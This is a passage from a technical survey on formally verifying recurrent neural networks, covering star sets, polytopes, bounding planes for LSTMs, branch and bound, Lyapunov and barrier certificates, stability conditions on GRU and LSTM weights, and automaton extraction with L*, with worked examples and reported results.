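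More generally, suppose each step multiplies the existing slack by a factor $g$ and adds new slack $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the slack after 50 steps is just under 0.1 if $g$ is 0.9, exactly 0.5 if $g$ is 1, and about 11.6 if $g$ is 1.1. A tighter enclosure of each unit reduces $\delta$. Tracking how units depend on each other can also reduce $g$, and reducing $g$ matters far more over a long horizon.

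A verifier can bound each unit by a sloping line instead of two constants. For $a$ between −1 and 1, $\sigma(a)$ stays within 0.0071 of the line $0.5 + 0.231a$, and $\sigma(-a)$ stays equally close to $0.5 - 0.231a$. When the verifier adds the lines, the terms in $a$ cancel, so $\sigma(a) + \sigma(-a)$ lies between 0.986 and 1.014. The verifier keeps substituting lines for units back through the layers and time steps until only the original inputs remain.

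### Star sets for ReLU networks

Tran and colleagues use star sets in an exact method and an approximate one. The exact method splits a star in two at each ReLU whose input can have either sign. With $n$ hidden units and $p$ outputs, it can produce up to $2^{Tn+p}$ stars after $T$ steps. It does not build an unrolled network, but its worst case is as bad as if it did, and each star gains variables and constraints at every step.

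The experiments tested certification of speaker recognition, with the same 25 inputs and perturbation of 0.01 that Jacoby and colleagues used for their tool RnnVerify. On a small network with one hidden layer, the exact method was on average about ten times as fast at 20 steps as RNSVerify, the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues. The amount of computation varied greatly between inputs. Ten needed only one star even at 20 steps. For another, the number of stars grew from 3 at five steps to 34 at ten, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, and the running time grew from 0.05 to 378 seconds.

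The approximate method keeps a single star. It replaces each ReLU that could split with the triangle that a MILP solver gets by relaxing the either-or variable, which adds one new variable and three constraints. The size of the triangle depends on the range of the unit's sum. The verifier can compute this range exactly with linear programs or estimate it quickly from the limits on the coefficients, and a relaxation factor sets how many units use each option. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs each method proved robust at 20 steps, with average times.

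| Memory units | RnnVerify | Star, exact ranges | Star, estimated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (5.0 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 23 (0.05 s) |
| 2, then 2 | 25 (8.3 s) | 9 (92 s) | 6 (0.28 s) |
| 4 | 12 (151 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| 4, then 2 | 15 (14 s) | 18 (14 s) | 15 (0.33 s) |
| 4, then 4 | 8 (2.6 s) | 21 (509 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |
| 8 | 2 (14 s) | 17 (11 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |

Over all horizons from 2 to 20, the star method with exact ranges proved about 1,670 of the 1,900 queries on the four larger networks, and RnnVerify proved about 970. Tran and colleagues give 1,241 for RnnVerify in their text, but neither their detailed results nor the count by Jacoby and colleagues supports that number. The improvement is therefore larger than the 35 per cent that Tran and colleagues claim.

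RnnVerify's proofs may be unreliable. According to Tran and colleagues, it declared the small network robust for all 25 inputs at every horizon, but their exact method found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. Part of the discrepancy could be because Jacoby and colleagues checked only whether the second-placed speaker could overtake the first, while Tran and colleagues checked every speaker. However, RnnVerify still reported all 25 inputs as robust when Tran and colleagues raised the perturbation a hundredfold, to 1, which suggests a fault in the tool or in the way it formulates its queries.

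### A decision task with 110 steps

Zhang and colleagues used polytopes over a much longer horizon, but on a very small ReLU network with seven hidden units. The network imitates people and animals in a neuroscience test where the subject watches dots that move at random but drift slightly left or right, then reports the direction of the drift. The network waits for ten steps, receives a noisy signal for 50, and has another 50 to respond. Its output must be at least 0.5 for one direction, or at most −0.5 for the other, throughout the last ten steps.

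The main requirement was that the network choose correctly if every signal value lies in a given range on one side of zero. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 ranges with a limit of 100 minutes each, and the requirement held in 27 of them. They compared three versions of their method:

- The basic version propagates exact polytopes and uses intervals to discard those that are clearly safe.
- The second version merges polytopes once there are more than 50. If a merged polytope overlaps the unsafe region, the verifier returns to the exact pieces and continues from there.
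- The third version searches for invariants. It pushes the faces of a polytope outwards until the polytope contains every state that can follow from it, and gives up the attempt if the polytope becomes unsafe. An invariant covers only one phase of the task, because the permitted inputs change between phases.

Intervals alone settled 19 ranges. Of eight harder ranges with positive signals, the basic polytope version solved four, the version with merging solved seven, and the version with invariants solved all eight, in 19 minutes on average. An exact star-set method from the verification toolbox NNV solved none of the eight, and an approximate one solved three. For the three harder ranges with negative signals, the star methods solved each in about half a second, while all three polytope versions ran out of time.

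The results differ because the sign of the signals affects what grows. With positive signals, the number of polytopes grew very rapidly, but an invariant makes most of them unnecessary. Negative signals instead increased the number of faces per polytope, to about 100,000 within 15 steps, and star sets do not need to list faces. Both numbers grew when a single strong signal had the opposite sign, and in that setting the invariant version solved 23 of 48 cases and exact stars solved 29.

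These proofs use floating-point arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues consider the rounding errors insignificant but acknowledge that their results are sensitive to them. A model checker with exact arithmetic could also solve variants of the main requirement, but took more than 20 hours.

### Enclosing a gate between two planes

An LSTM is not piecewise linear, so polytopes and star sets cannot represent its reachable hidden states exactly. Each LSTM unit computes three products. Two have the form $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, and the third, which involves the previous cell state, has the form $\sigma(x)\,y$. A GRU unit also computes three products, one of them inside the candidate state.

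Plotted over $x$ and $y$, such a product is a curved surface. A verifier encloses it between two planes:

$$A_l x + B_l y + C_l \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; A_u x + B_u y + C_u$$

For $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, the product $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ lies between −0.557 and 0.557. Interval bounds enclose its surface between two horizontal planes at those heights, 1.11 apart. The planes $0.38y - 0.183$ and $0.38y + 0.183$ also enclose the surface but are 0.37 apart. They also retain the product's dependence on $y$, so later steps can use it to cancel terms.

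The main tools differ in how they choose the planes. Lin and colleagues trace this work to POPQORN (2019), which bounded the curved functions with linear ones and substituted these bounds backward from the output to the first layer. It could handle only a limited number of neurons, and its bounds were often loose. Cert-RNN (2021) used tangents to tighten the bounds on sigmoid and tanh, and handled the products in several separate cases.

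Prover (2021) turned the choice of planes into an optimisation problem. It samples points on the surface and uses linear programming to find the upper plane with the smallest total vertical distance to them, then does the same for the lower plane. A plane that clears every sampled point may still cut the surface between them, which would make the proofs unsound, so Prover checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary.

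Lin and colleagues' own tool, DeepPrism (November 2025), considers the solid between the two planes, a box with a sloping top and bottom that they call a truncated rectangular prism. The volume is the area of the base times the height at the centre. DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of this height and a measure of how steeply the planes slope:

$$0.674\,\big(z^u_c - z^l_c\big) + 0.326\left(\sum_{i=1}^{4} |z^u_i - z^u_c| + \sum_{i=1}^{4} |z^l_i - z^l_c|\right)$$

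Here $z^u_c$ and $z^l_c$ are the heights of the upper and lower planes at the centre, and $z^u_i$ and $z^l_i$ are their heights at the four corners. The weight 0.674 comes from a search over values between 0 and 1.

Solving for the two planes together gives the same answer as solving for each alone, because every term in the formula involves only one plane and each plane has its own constraints. Lin and colleagues nevertheless present the joint treatment as the key improvement over Prover. The volume is also the sum of the two distances that Prover approximates by sampling, so the new element is the penalty on steep planes. A flatter plane may leave slightly more space around the surface, but it limits the highest and lowest values that the product can pass to the next step.

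All these LSTM tools certify classifiers. The survey table mentioned earlier covers reinforcement-learning policies, so its two entries for recurrent networks reflect work on control more than work on recurrent networks in general. The wider field has at least five tools: POPQORN, Cert-RNN, Prover, DeepPrism and the star method.

### Certified rates for LSTMs

Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism with Prover and with RNN-Guard, a 2023 tool that uses a different kind of region. The first task was recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, with each image cut into four or seven frames that the LSTM reads in turn. The table shows how many of 100 images each tool certified with a perturbation of 0.012.

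| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took between 1.8 and 6.2 seconds, 11 to 22 per cent longer than Prover. Its advantage over Prover was greatest where Prover performed poorly, which was on small networks, networks with several layers, or inputs with more frames. An image without a certificate may still be robust, so the certification rates are lower bounds on the networks' true robustness.

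The advantage was smaller on other tasks. On recordings of 35 spoken commands, DeepPrism certified 46 per cent and Prover 44 per cent at the weakest noise level, −100 decibels, and both certified 3 per cent at −80. On spoken digits at −80 decibels, the rates were 72 and 70 per cent. On film reviews, which the LSTM classifies as positive or negative, the rates were 84 and 77 per cent when the numbers encoding the words were perturbed by 0.05, and 2 and 0 per cent at 0.15. RNN-Guard's reported rates on spoken digits match its rates on film reviews at the first five noise levels, which suggests a copying error.

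Both tools can tighten their bounds by dividing the rectangle under the surface into smaller regions. They compute planes for each region and blend them, using gradient descent to find the weights that best support the proof. For the two-layer network with 32 units and four frames, DeepPrism with two triangles certified 68 per cent at a perturbation of 0.014 in 12 seconds, and 18 per cent at 0.020 in 14 seconds. With 16 rectangles, it certified 96 and 64 per cent, in about 38 seconds.

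Longer sequences remain difficult even with the finest division. For the one-layer network with 32 units, the rate at a perturbation of 0.014 fell from 72 per cent with four frames to 32 per cent with seven. A controller running at 50 steps per second takes seven steps in 0.14 seconds.

### Splitting the problem where the bounds are loose

A verifier can split a unit's range instead of looking for better planes. It bounds each part separately and splits again where the proof fails. This method, called branch and bound, splits cases as ReLU solvers do but uses fast approximate bounds in each case.

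A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so zero is the obvious place to split it, but curved functions have no such point. Lin and Hong cite *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, presented at the TACAS conference in 2025, as an earlier method that branches on curved functions. They criticise existing refinement methods for either splitting too broadly or ignoring which time steps matter most.

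In a recurrent network, the time step at which the verifier splits a unit matters because slack in the bounds at an early step passes through all the later ones. Lin and Hong illustrate this with a two-step network. The initial lower bound on the correct class's score is 0.18 and the upper bound on any other class's score is 0.21, so the verifier can't certify the input. It then splits one unit at the first step, whose pre-activation sum lies between −0.04 and 0.09. The two bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in the positive half, and 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative half. The correct class now scores highest in both halves, so the verifier certifies the input without splitting the second step.

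The method, published in June 2026, considers only units whose sums can be positive or negative. It ranks them by SHAP score, which estimates how much each unit contributes to the output, then keeps the top five and splits the earliest first. A full search therefore makes at most 31 splits. For the sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM, it chooses the splitting point that leaves the smallest total area between the function and its bounding lines.

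The experiments used the first 50 samples of each data set and set the same maximum Euclidean size for the perturbation at every time step. For each sample, Lin and Hong started at 0.005 and raised this maximum in steps of 0.001, up to 0.1, until the bounds without splitting failed. They then tested whether splitting could certify the sample at that size. A success can therefore mean that splitting increased the certified perturbation by as little as 0.001.

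Some results for plain recurrent networks follow. CIFAR10 contains small photographs, which the network reads as a sequence. The stroke data record the pen movements of handwritten digits. Each entry gives the number of successes and, after the slash, the number of samples that needed splitting.

| Task | Steps | Hidden units | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 16 | 24/43 | 35/50 |
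| CIFAR10 | 32 | 16 | 18/50 | 16/50 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | 128 | 4/50 | 4/50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 16 | 20/50 | 30/50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 16 | 5/50 | 16/50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 128 | 6/50 | 1/50 |

The fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the slack as sequences get longer. Wider networks also have more candidate units to split, although the effect of width is less regular. Splitting always took longer than computing the bounds alone, especially for tanh, because the verifier must recompute the curved bounds in every part. Choosing which units to split took comparatively little of the time.

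Lin and Hong also tested small LSTMs, with 4 to 32 hidden units and at most seven steps, on MNIST images. With eight units and two steps, splitting succeeded for 38 of the 49 samples that needed it. With seven steps, it succeeded for 15 of 50, and for 8 of 50 with 16 or 32 units. They leave GRUs to future work, as do Tran and colleagues.

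## Stability and safe-region proofs from control theory

Control theorists look for a single function of the system's state that changes in a known direction at every step. A proof about one step then covers runs of any length, as with the inductive invariants described earlier. Step-by-step bounds on the hidden state, by contrast, usually loosen as the horizon grows.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

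A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that a system settles at an equilibrium, a state it never leaves if nothing disturbs it. Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, state the conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps. With the equilibrium at zero, they are

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(z) > 0 \;\text{ and }\; V(z_{\text{next}}) < V(z) \;\text{ for every } z \neq 0$$

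A barrier function $B$ proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It must be at most 0 in every initial state and above 0 in every unsafe state. If it is at most 0 before a step, it must also be at most 0 after the step, for every permitted input.

With a recurrent controller, the state $z$ has to include the hidden state. Let $x$ be the difference between a tank's level and its target. At each step, the controller removes half of the difference it read one step earlier, which it stores as a memory $h$ (if $h$ is negative, it adds water):

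$$x_{k+1} = x_k - h_k, \qquad h_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$$

No function of $x$ alone can be a Lyapunov function here, because a tank at its target ($x = 0$) with a memory of $h = -1$ moves to $x = 1$, and the function would rise from zero to a positive value. Substituting the update rule shows that $V = (x-h)^2 + h^2$ halves at every step, so $V$ is a Lyapunov function.

| Step | Difference $x$ | Memory $h$ | $V$ |
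|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

If the level must stay within 2 of its target, the same function provides the barrier $B = V - 2$. For a given $x$, the smallest possible $V$ is $x^2/2$, so $B$ is above 0 whenever the difference exceeds 2. Every run that starts with $V \le 2$ therefore stays safe forever. This safe region is an ellipse in the plane of level and memory. It includes a difference of 2 with a memory of 1, which leads to a difference of 1, but not a difference of 2 with a memory of −1, which leads to a difference of 3.

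### Input-to-state stability and contraction

A network that receives inputs does not settle at a single state, so control theorists use a weaker property. A network is input-to-state stable (ISS) if its memory obeys a bound of the form

$$\|h_k\| \le \beta(\|h_0\|, k) + \gamma\big(\max_t \|x_t\|\big)$$

The first term depends on the initial memory and shrinks to zero over time. The second depends on the largest input and is zero if all inputs are zero. The cell that keeps half of its memory, $v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,v_{t-1} + x_t)$, satisfies

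$$v_k \le 0.5^k\, v_0 + 2 \max_t |x_t|$$

because each step halves the old contribution and adds at most $|x_t|$, and $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. For an initial memory of zero and inputs up to 3, this gives the bound of 6 found earlier.

Incremental input-to-state stability compares two runs of the same network. It bounds the distance between their memories by one term that depends on the initial distance and fades, plus another that depends on the largest difference between their inputs. A closely related property is contraction, which means that two memories receiving the same inputs move closer by at least a fixed factor at every step. For the cell, let the two memories be $v$ and $w$. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so

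$$|v_t - w_t| \le |(0.5\,v_{t-1} + x_t) - (0.5\,w_{t-1} + x_t)| = 0.5\,|v_{t-1} - w_{t-1}|$$

After ten steps, memories that started at 0 and 6 differ by less than 0.006, so the cell's memory depends almost entirely on the last ten inputs. If the two input sequences differ by at most 0.1 at each step, the memories eventually differ by at most about 0.2, however long the run. The original memory cell, which keeps everything, has neither property. With inputs of zero, its memories of 0 and 6 stay 6 apart.

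Forgetting can conflict with the task. In experiments by Heess and colleagues, a robot arm had to remember a target shown only in the first of 80 observations. A memory that halves at every step would lose the target almost at once, but one that shrinks by 1 per cent per step would still hold about 45 per cent of the signal at the end.

### Conditions on the weights of GRUs and LSTMs

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derived conditions that an engineer can check directly from a GRU's weights. They assume inputs between −1 and 1. In the notation used earlier, let $U_z$, $U_r$ and $U_h$ be the parts of $W_z$, $W_r$ and $W_h$ that multiply the memory. The norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. Upper limits on the gates and the candidate follow from the weights, for example $\bar r = \sigma(\|[W_r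 \;\; b_r]\|)$ and $\bar h = \tanh(\|[W_h \;\; b_h]\|)$. The GRU is input-to-state stable if

$$\bar r\,\|U_h\| < 1$$

The reason is that the new memory is a weighted average of the old memory and the candidate, and the old memory enters the candidate multiplied by at most $\bar r\,\|U_h\|$. If the memory also starts between −1 and 1, the GRU is incrementally stable if

$$\|U_h\|\left(\tfrac14\|U_r\| + \bar r\right) + \tfrac14\,\frac{1+\bar h}{1-\bar z}\,\|U_z\| < 1$$

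The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. A network with a long memory needs an update gate close to 1, so dividing by $1-\bar z$ makes the condition hard to meet. If the gate can reach 0.99, $\|U_z\|$ must be below 0.04, so the memory can barely affect the gate.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a GRU with one unit, one input, all six weights equal to 0.5 and no biases fails the second condition, whose left side is about 1.25. The network is still contracting, because the derivative of the new memory with respect to the old one never exceeds 0.84, so two memories with the same inputs move at least 16 per cent closer at every step.

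For LSTMs, the later survey by Bonassi and colleagues lists similar conditions. Here $U_f$, $U_i$, $U_o$ and $U_c$ multiply the old $h$, and $\bar g$ is the upper limit on the candidate. The norms of these matrices are now Euclidean, meaning the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. An LSTM is input-to-state stable if

$$\bar f + \bar o\,\bar i\,\|U_c\| < 1$$

The incremental condition uses the largest value that the cell state can sustain, $\kappa = \bar i\,\bar g/(1-\bar f)$:

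$$\bar f + \bar o\left(\tfrac14\|U_f\|\,\kappa + \bar i\,\|U_c\| + \tfrac14\|U_i\|\,\bar g\right) + \tfrac14(1-\bar f)\tanh(\kappa)\,\|U_o\| < 1$$

It also requires $\tfrac14 \bar f \tanh(\kappa)\,\|U_o\| < 1$. The limit on the forget gate plays the same role as $\bar z$ in the GRU, since a value near 1 makes $\kappa$ very large.

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini tested the GRU condition on a simulation of four connected water tanks with two pumps. The network modelled the plant rather than controlling it. It had three layers of seven units and predicted the two measured levels, with the other two hidden. During training, a penalty pushed the weights towards the incremental condition. The trained network scored an average fit of 97.05 per cent on the test data, where 100 is a perfect prediction, against 97.21 per cent for a network trained without the penalty. Training with the penalty took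 640 passes through the data instead of 383. The network trained without it did not meet the condition, as the left side of the inequality exceeded the limit by more than 3,000.

The accuracy cost was small partly because the tanks are themselves stable. The survey advises against enforcing the conditions on a model of a plant with an unstable equilibrium, such as an upright pendulum. Accuracy can still be poor when the plant is stable. In *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) trained a stable GRU on Silverbox, a data set from an electrical circuit that imitates a vibrating mechanical system. Its error on the full main test was 24.38 millivolts, compared with 2.80 for a published GRU without the constraint. The condition alone may not explain this gap, because a stable minimal gated unit network, which has a simpler gate, reached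 6.88 millivolts. On a third task, a simulated chemical reactor, De Carli and colleagues trained GRUs 30 times without the penalty, and none met the incremental condition at any point in training. Engineers who want to use these tests therefore need to plan for them before training.

### One certificate for the network and the plant

Conditions on the network alone do not prove that a closed loop is stable. Suppose the halving cell controls a plant that also halves its own state:

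$$x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k + h_k, \qquad h_{k+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_k + x_k)$$

A stability proof has to cover the two parts together. Each part settles at zero if it receives no input, but when they are connected and both start at 1, both move to 1.5, then 2.25, and keep growing by half at every step.

Hilgert and Schwung prove stability for a loop that contains a recurrent soft sensor, a network that estimates a quantity no instrument measures. The controller is a conventional PI controller, which responds to the current error and the accumulated past error. The plant, the controller and the network each have a memory, and one Lyapunov function covers all three. The function adds integrals of the activation functions to a quadratic expression, which makes it less conservative than a quadratic alone. Finding the function means solving a set of linear matrix inequalities, which standard optimisation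 software can do.

The method requires a linear system connected to fixed functions that each take one number. Standard GRU and LSTM gates do not fit this form because they multiply two varying quantities. Hilgert and Schwung therefore designed a new gated network that fits, and report that it predicted as accurately as GRUs and LSTMs on a NASA benchmark. They applied the method to a linearised boiler model. The certificate is global, so it covers every state of the model, but a linearised model describes a real boiler well only near one operating point.

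Here the network is a sensor and the controller is conventional. The cart-and-pole proofs of Hosseini and colleagues are more relevant to a recurrent network that acts as the controller, because their invariants cover the plant and the hidden state together and serve the same purpose as a barrier function.

### A learner and a checker

A common way to find a certificate is to split the work between two programs. A learner proposes a function that meets the certificate conditions at a finite list of states. A checker, often an SMT solver, then searches all states for one that violates the conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its list and tries again. If the checker proves that none exists, the function is a valid certificate.

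For the tank with the delayed controller, the learner could search for values of $p$ and $q$ in $V = x^2 + p\,xh + q\,h^2$.

| Round | Proposed $V$ | Counterexample | Change in $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x^2 + h^2$ | $x = 1$, $h = -1$ | rises from 2 to 4.25 |
| 2 | $x^2 + 5h^2$ | $x = 1$, $h = 0$ | rises from 1 to 2.25 |
| 3 | $x^2 - 2xh + 2h^2$ | none | halves at every step |

The third function is the one used earlier, written out. The learner can use any method, however unreliable, because the proof depends only on the checker. The loop may run forever, but this does not show that the system is unstable, since a different type of function might work.

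The certificate is often a neural network, and the learner may adjust the controller as well. The checker then has to handle the certificate, the controller and the plant together. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* notes that SMT solvers severely limit the size of the networks in such proofs. For plants in continuous time, it found verified certificates only for linear controllers with a single layer.

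A hidden state makes the search much larger. A cart and pole have four state variables, and an LSTM with 16 units adds 32 more. Testing ten values of each variable takes 10,000 combinations for the plant alone and $10^{36}$ for the plant and LSTM together.

### From a safe envelope to a condition on each step

The same 2024 paper avoids this search by reusing safety proofs that already exist for the plant. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a proven envelope of acceptable actions, as described earlier. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only if the distance and speed meet certain conditions. The method has four steps.

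1. An engineer proves, in a logic for systems with continuous motion, that any controller that stays inside the envelope keeps the plant safe. The proof supplies an invariant $I(s)$, which describes the plant states it covers.
2. A program converts the envelope into a formula $C(s, a)$, which is true if action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$.
3. A verifier searches for a state in which the network $g$ chooses an unacceptable action:

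$$\exists s : \; I(s) \;\text{ and not }\; C(s, g(s))$$

4. If no such state exists, the original safety proof also applies to the plant with the network, for an unlimited time.

The third step is difficult because the formulas contain products of variables and many combinations of "and" and "or", while most network verifiers accept only simple linear constraints. A second algorithm, Mosaic, divides the problem into linear queries and checks each possible counterexample against the exact formula. For the aircraft study below, a simpler division could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

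The study checked eight collision-avoidance networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". It assumed that the other aircraft flies level.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | 0 |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | 0 |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
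| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check, because the linear approximation alone produced spurious counterexamples. In the unsafe reversal from climb to descent mentioned earlier, a near mid-air collision follows six seconds after the advice. The two positive results are also narrow, because they exclude "clear of conflict" as a possible new advisory and because a partial search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft could climb or descend.

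All these networks are feed-forward. With a recurrent network, the envelope and its proof could stay the same, because they concern only the plant and the actions. The search, however, would have to include the hidden state:

$$\exists s, h : \; J(s, h) \;\text{ and not }\; C(s, g(s, h))$$

Here $J$ must hold for every pair of plant state and hidden state that can occur together. For a GRU whose hidden state starts between −1 and 1, the simplest choice combines $I(s)$ with every hidden state in that range. A proof using this choice would be valid, but the search could fail on pairs that can't occur, as with the noisy tank sensor. The existing proof for the plant doesn't include the joint invariant that excludes these pairs.

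### Stable but unsafe, safe but unstable

A stability proof does not establish safety. In the tank with the delayed controller, from a difference of 2 and a memory of −1, the Lyapunov function $V$ falls from 10 to 5, but the difference rises to 3 and breaks the limit of 2, so the run is unsafe even though the loop is stable. Stability of the network alone proves even less because, like robustness, it holds for a network that never opens the valve.

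A controller can also keep a system safe without making it stable. With full inflow, the controller in the original tank example lowers the level from 100 to 90, then shuts the valve, and the level returns to 100. This cycle repeats forever. The level never exceeds 100, but because it never settles, an engineer who required a Lyapunov function would reject this safe controller.

The right certificate therefore depends on the requirement. A barrier function or an envelope proof can show that a tank never overflows, but not that its level reaches the target. A Lyapunov function shows that the level reaches the target, and it also proves safety if some bound on $V$ holds at every initial state and at no unsafe state. Input-to-state stability of a network guarantees only that its memory stays within some bound, so Bonassi and colleagues treat safety as a separate check in their survey, using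 the sampling procedure described earlier.

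## Checking a finite-state model of the network

A model checker verifies a machine with finitely many states by visiting every state the machine can reach. The result covers runs of any length, because every run stays within those states. A recurrent network has far too many hidden states for this, but an engineer can check a much smaller machine in its place.

The tank controller with the noisy sensor is a simple case. It stores one real number $u$, the highest level consistent with the readings so far. Suppose a machine rounds every reading up to a multiple of 5 and stores $u$ rounded the same way. Since $u$ never exceeds 110, the machine needs only 23 states. If the plant model also rounds the level up, there are at most 483 combinations of level and memory. A model checker can visit every reachable combination and confirm that the level never passes 100.

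This is easy because the meaning of $u$ is known. In a trained network, nobody knows what the hidden state stands for, so an algorithm has to find suitable states.

### Learning an automaton with L*

One older method divides the range of each hidden unit into intervals and treats every combination of intervals as a state. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried this with two intervals per unit in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. This gave their smallest networks $2^{50}$ possible states, and the method did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

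Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, can be used to learn a deterministic finite automaton from the network. This is a machine whose next state is determined by its current state and the next symbol in a sequence. It accepts the sequence if it ends in an accepting state. L* needs answers to two kinds of question. The first, a membership query, is whether the network accepts a given sequence, which can be answered by running the network once. The second, an equivalence query, is whether the network and a proposed automaton accept the same sequences. If they don't, the answer must include a sequence on which they differ.

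Let $a$ stand for opening a valve and $b$ for shutting it. Suppose a network accepts a log of commands if the log is empty or consists of $ab$ repeated one or more times. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) also works through this example. L* first tests the empty log, $a$, $b$, $aa$ and $ab$. Of these, the network accepts only the empty log and $ab$.

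L* treats two logs as leading to the same state until a test distinguishes them. Its first hypothesis therefore has only two states, an accepting start state and a rejecting state. Either command moves the automaton from the start state to the rejecting state. From there, $b$ returns it to the start state and $a$ leaves it in the rejecting state.

This automaton accepts $bb$, but the network rejects it, so $bb$ is a counterexample. It shows that the logs $a$ and $b$ cannot lead to the same state, because the network accepts $ab$ but rejects $bb$. L* adds the suffix $b$ as a test in its table, where 1 means that the network accepts.

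| Log so far | As it stands | Followed by $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| $aa$ | 0 | 0 |
| $ab$ | 1 | 0 |
| $ba$ | 0 | 0 |
| $bb$ | 0 | 0 |

The table has three different rows, so the new automaton has three states: valve shut, valve open, and an error state that it never leaves. This automaton is correct. L* needed answers for 14 different sequences, including two longer logs that start with $bb$.

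Equivalence queries are the difficult part. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that recurrent networks with exact arithmetic can simulate any Turing machine, so no algorithm can answer these queries for every network. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the L* automaton with a second automaton, built by dividing up the hidden states. When the two disagree on a sequence, running the network on it shows which is wrong. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but both automata may still differ from the network even when they agree with each other.

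Their method recovered the exact automaton behind the training data within a 30-second limit in 36 of 54 experiments with GRUs and LSTMs. They also tried balanced brackets, a language that no finite automaton can recognise at every depth of nesting. Each counterexample added one level, and the automata reached depth 8 within 400 seconds. When random sampling supplied the counterexamples, the automata reached only depth 2 for a GRU and depth 3 for an LSTM. The method also found an unbalanced sequence that the GRU accepted, and it exposed similar errors in a network trained on email addresses. For networks with such irregular behaviour, the automaton keeps growing until time runs out.

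L* also needs a finite set of input symbols because it tests every symbol in every state. An engineer must therefore sort continuous sensor readings into a finite number of ranges. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) addresses this limit with an algorithm that learns from recorded runs and accepts very large or infinite sets of symbols.

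### Letting the requirement guide the learning

An engineer could extract a complete automaton first and check it afterwards. But L* may then spend most of its time on details that have nothing to do with the requirement. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, check every hypothesis as soon as L* produces it. The requirement is itself an automaton, which accepts all permitted sequences. The method repeats these steps:

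1. L* proposes an automaton for the network.
2. A model checker looks for a sequence that this automaton accepts and the requirement forbids.
3. If there is one, the method runs the network on it. If the network accepts the sequence, the requirement is false and the method stops. Otherwise the sequence goes back to L* as a counterexample.
4. If there is none, the method samples sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such sequence also goes back to L*. If the sample contains none, the method reports that the requirement holds, with a statistical guarantee.

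Suppose no accepted valve log may begin with $b$. The first hypothesis above accepts $bb$, which breaks this rule. The network rejects $bb$, so the violation is spurious, but $bb$ is the counterexample that L* needs to build the correct automaton. The model checker found it without random sampling.

### From one violation to a family

An automaton can also show how to extend a violation. In one experiment, the network wrongly accepted the sequence $abcee$. In the learned automaton, the first four symbols formed a loop that led back to the starting state. The automaton gives the same result however many times the loop is repeated, which suggests that $abceabcee$ and versions with more repetitions are violations too. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the network on the versions with 1 to 100 repetitions, and it wrongly accepted all of them.

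These runs are necessary because the network's hidden state may not return to its earlier value when the automaton returns to an earlier state. Suppose each pass through the loop shifts a hidden value by 0.02, and the decision changes once the total shift reaches 0.5. The network then agrees with the automaton for 24 passes and disagrees on the 25th. Similarly, 100 successful repetitions do not prove that the 101st will succeed.

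Khmelnitsky and colleagues automated the search for such loops and found one for 81 of 109 violations. Their threshold was low, since they counted a loop if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions broke the requirement. Even so, an engineer can learn more about the fault from a repeating pattern than from a single long sequence.

### Comparison with sampling and with extracting first

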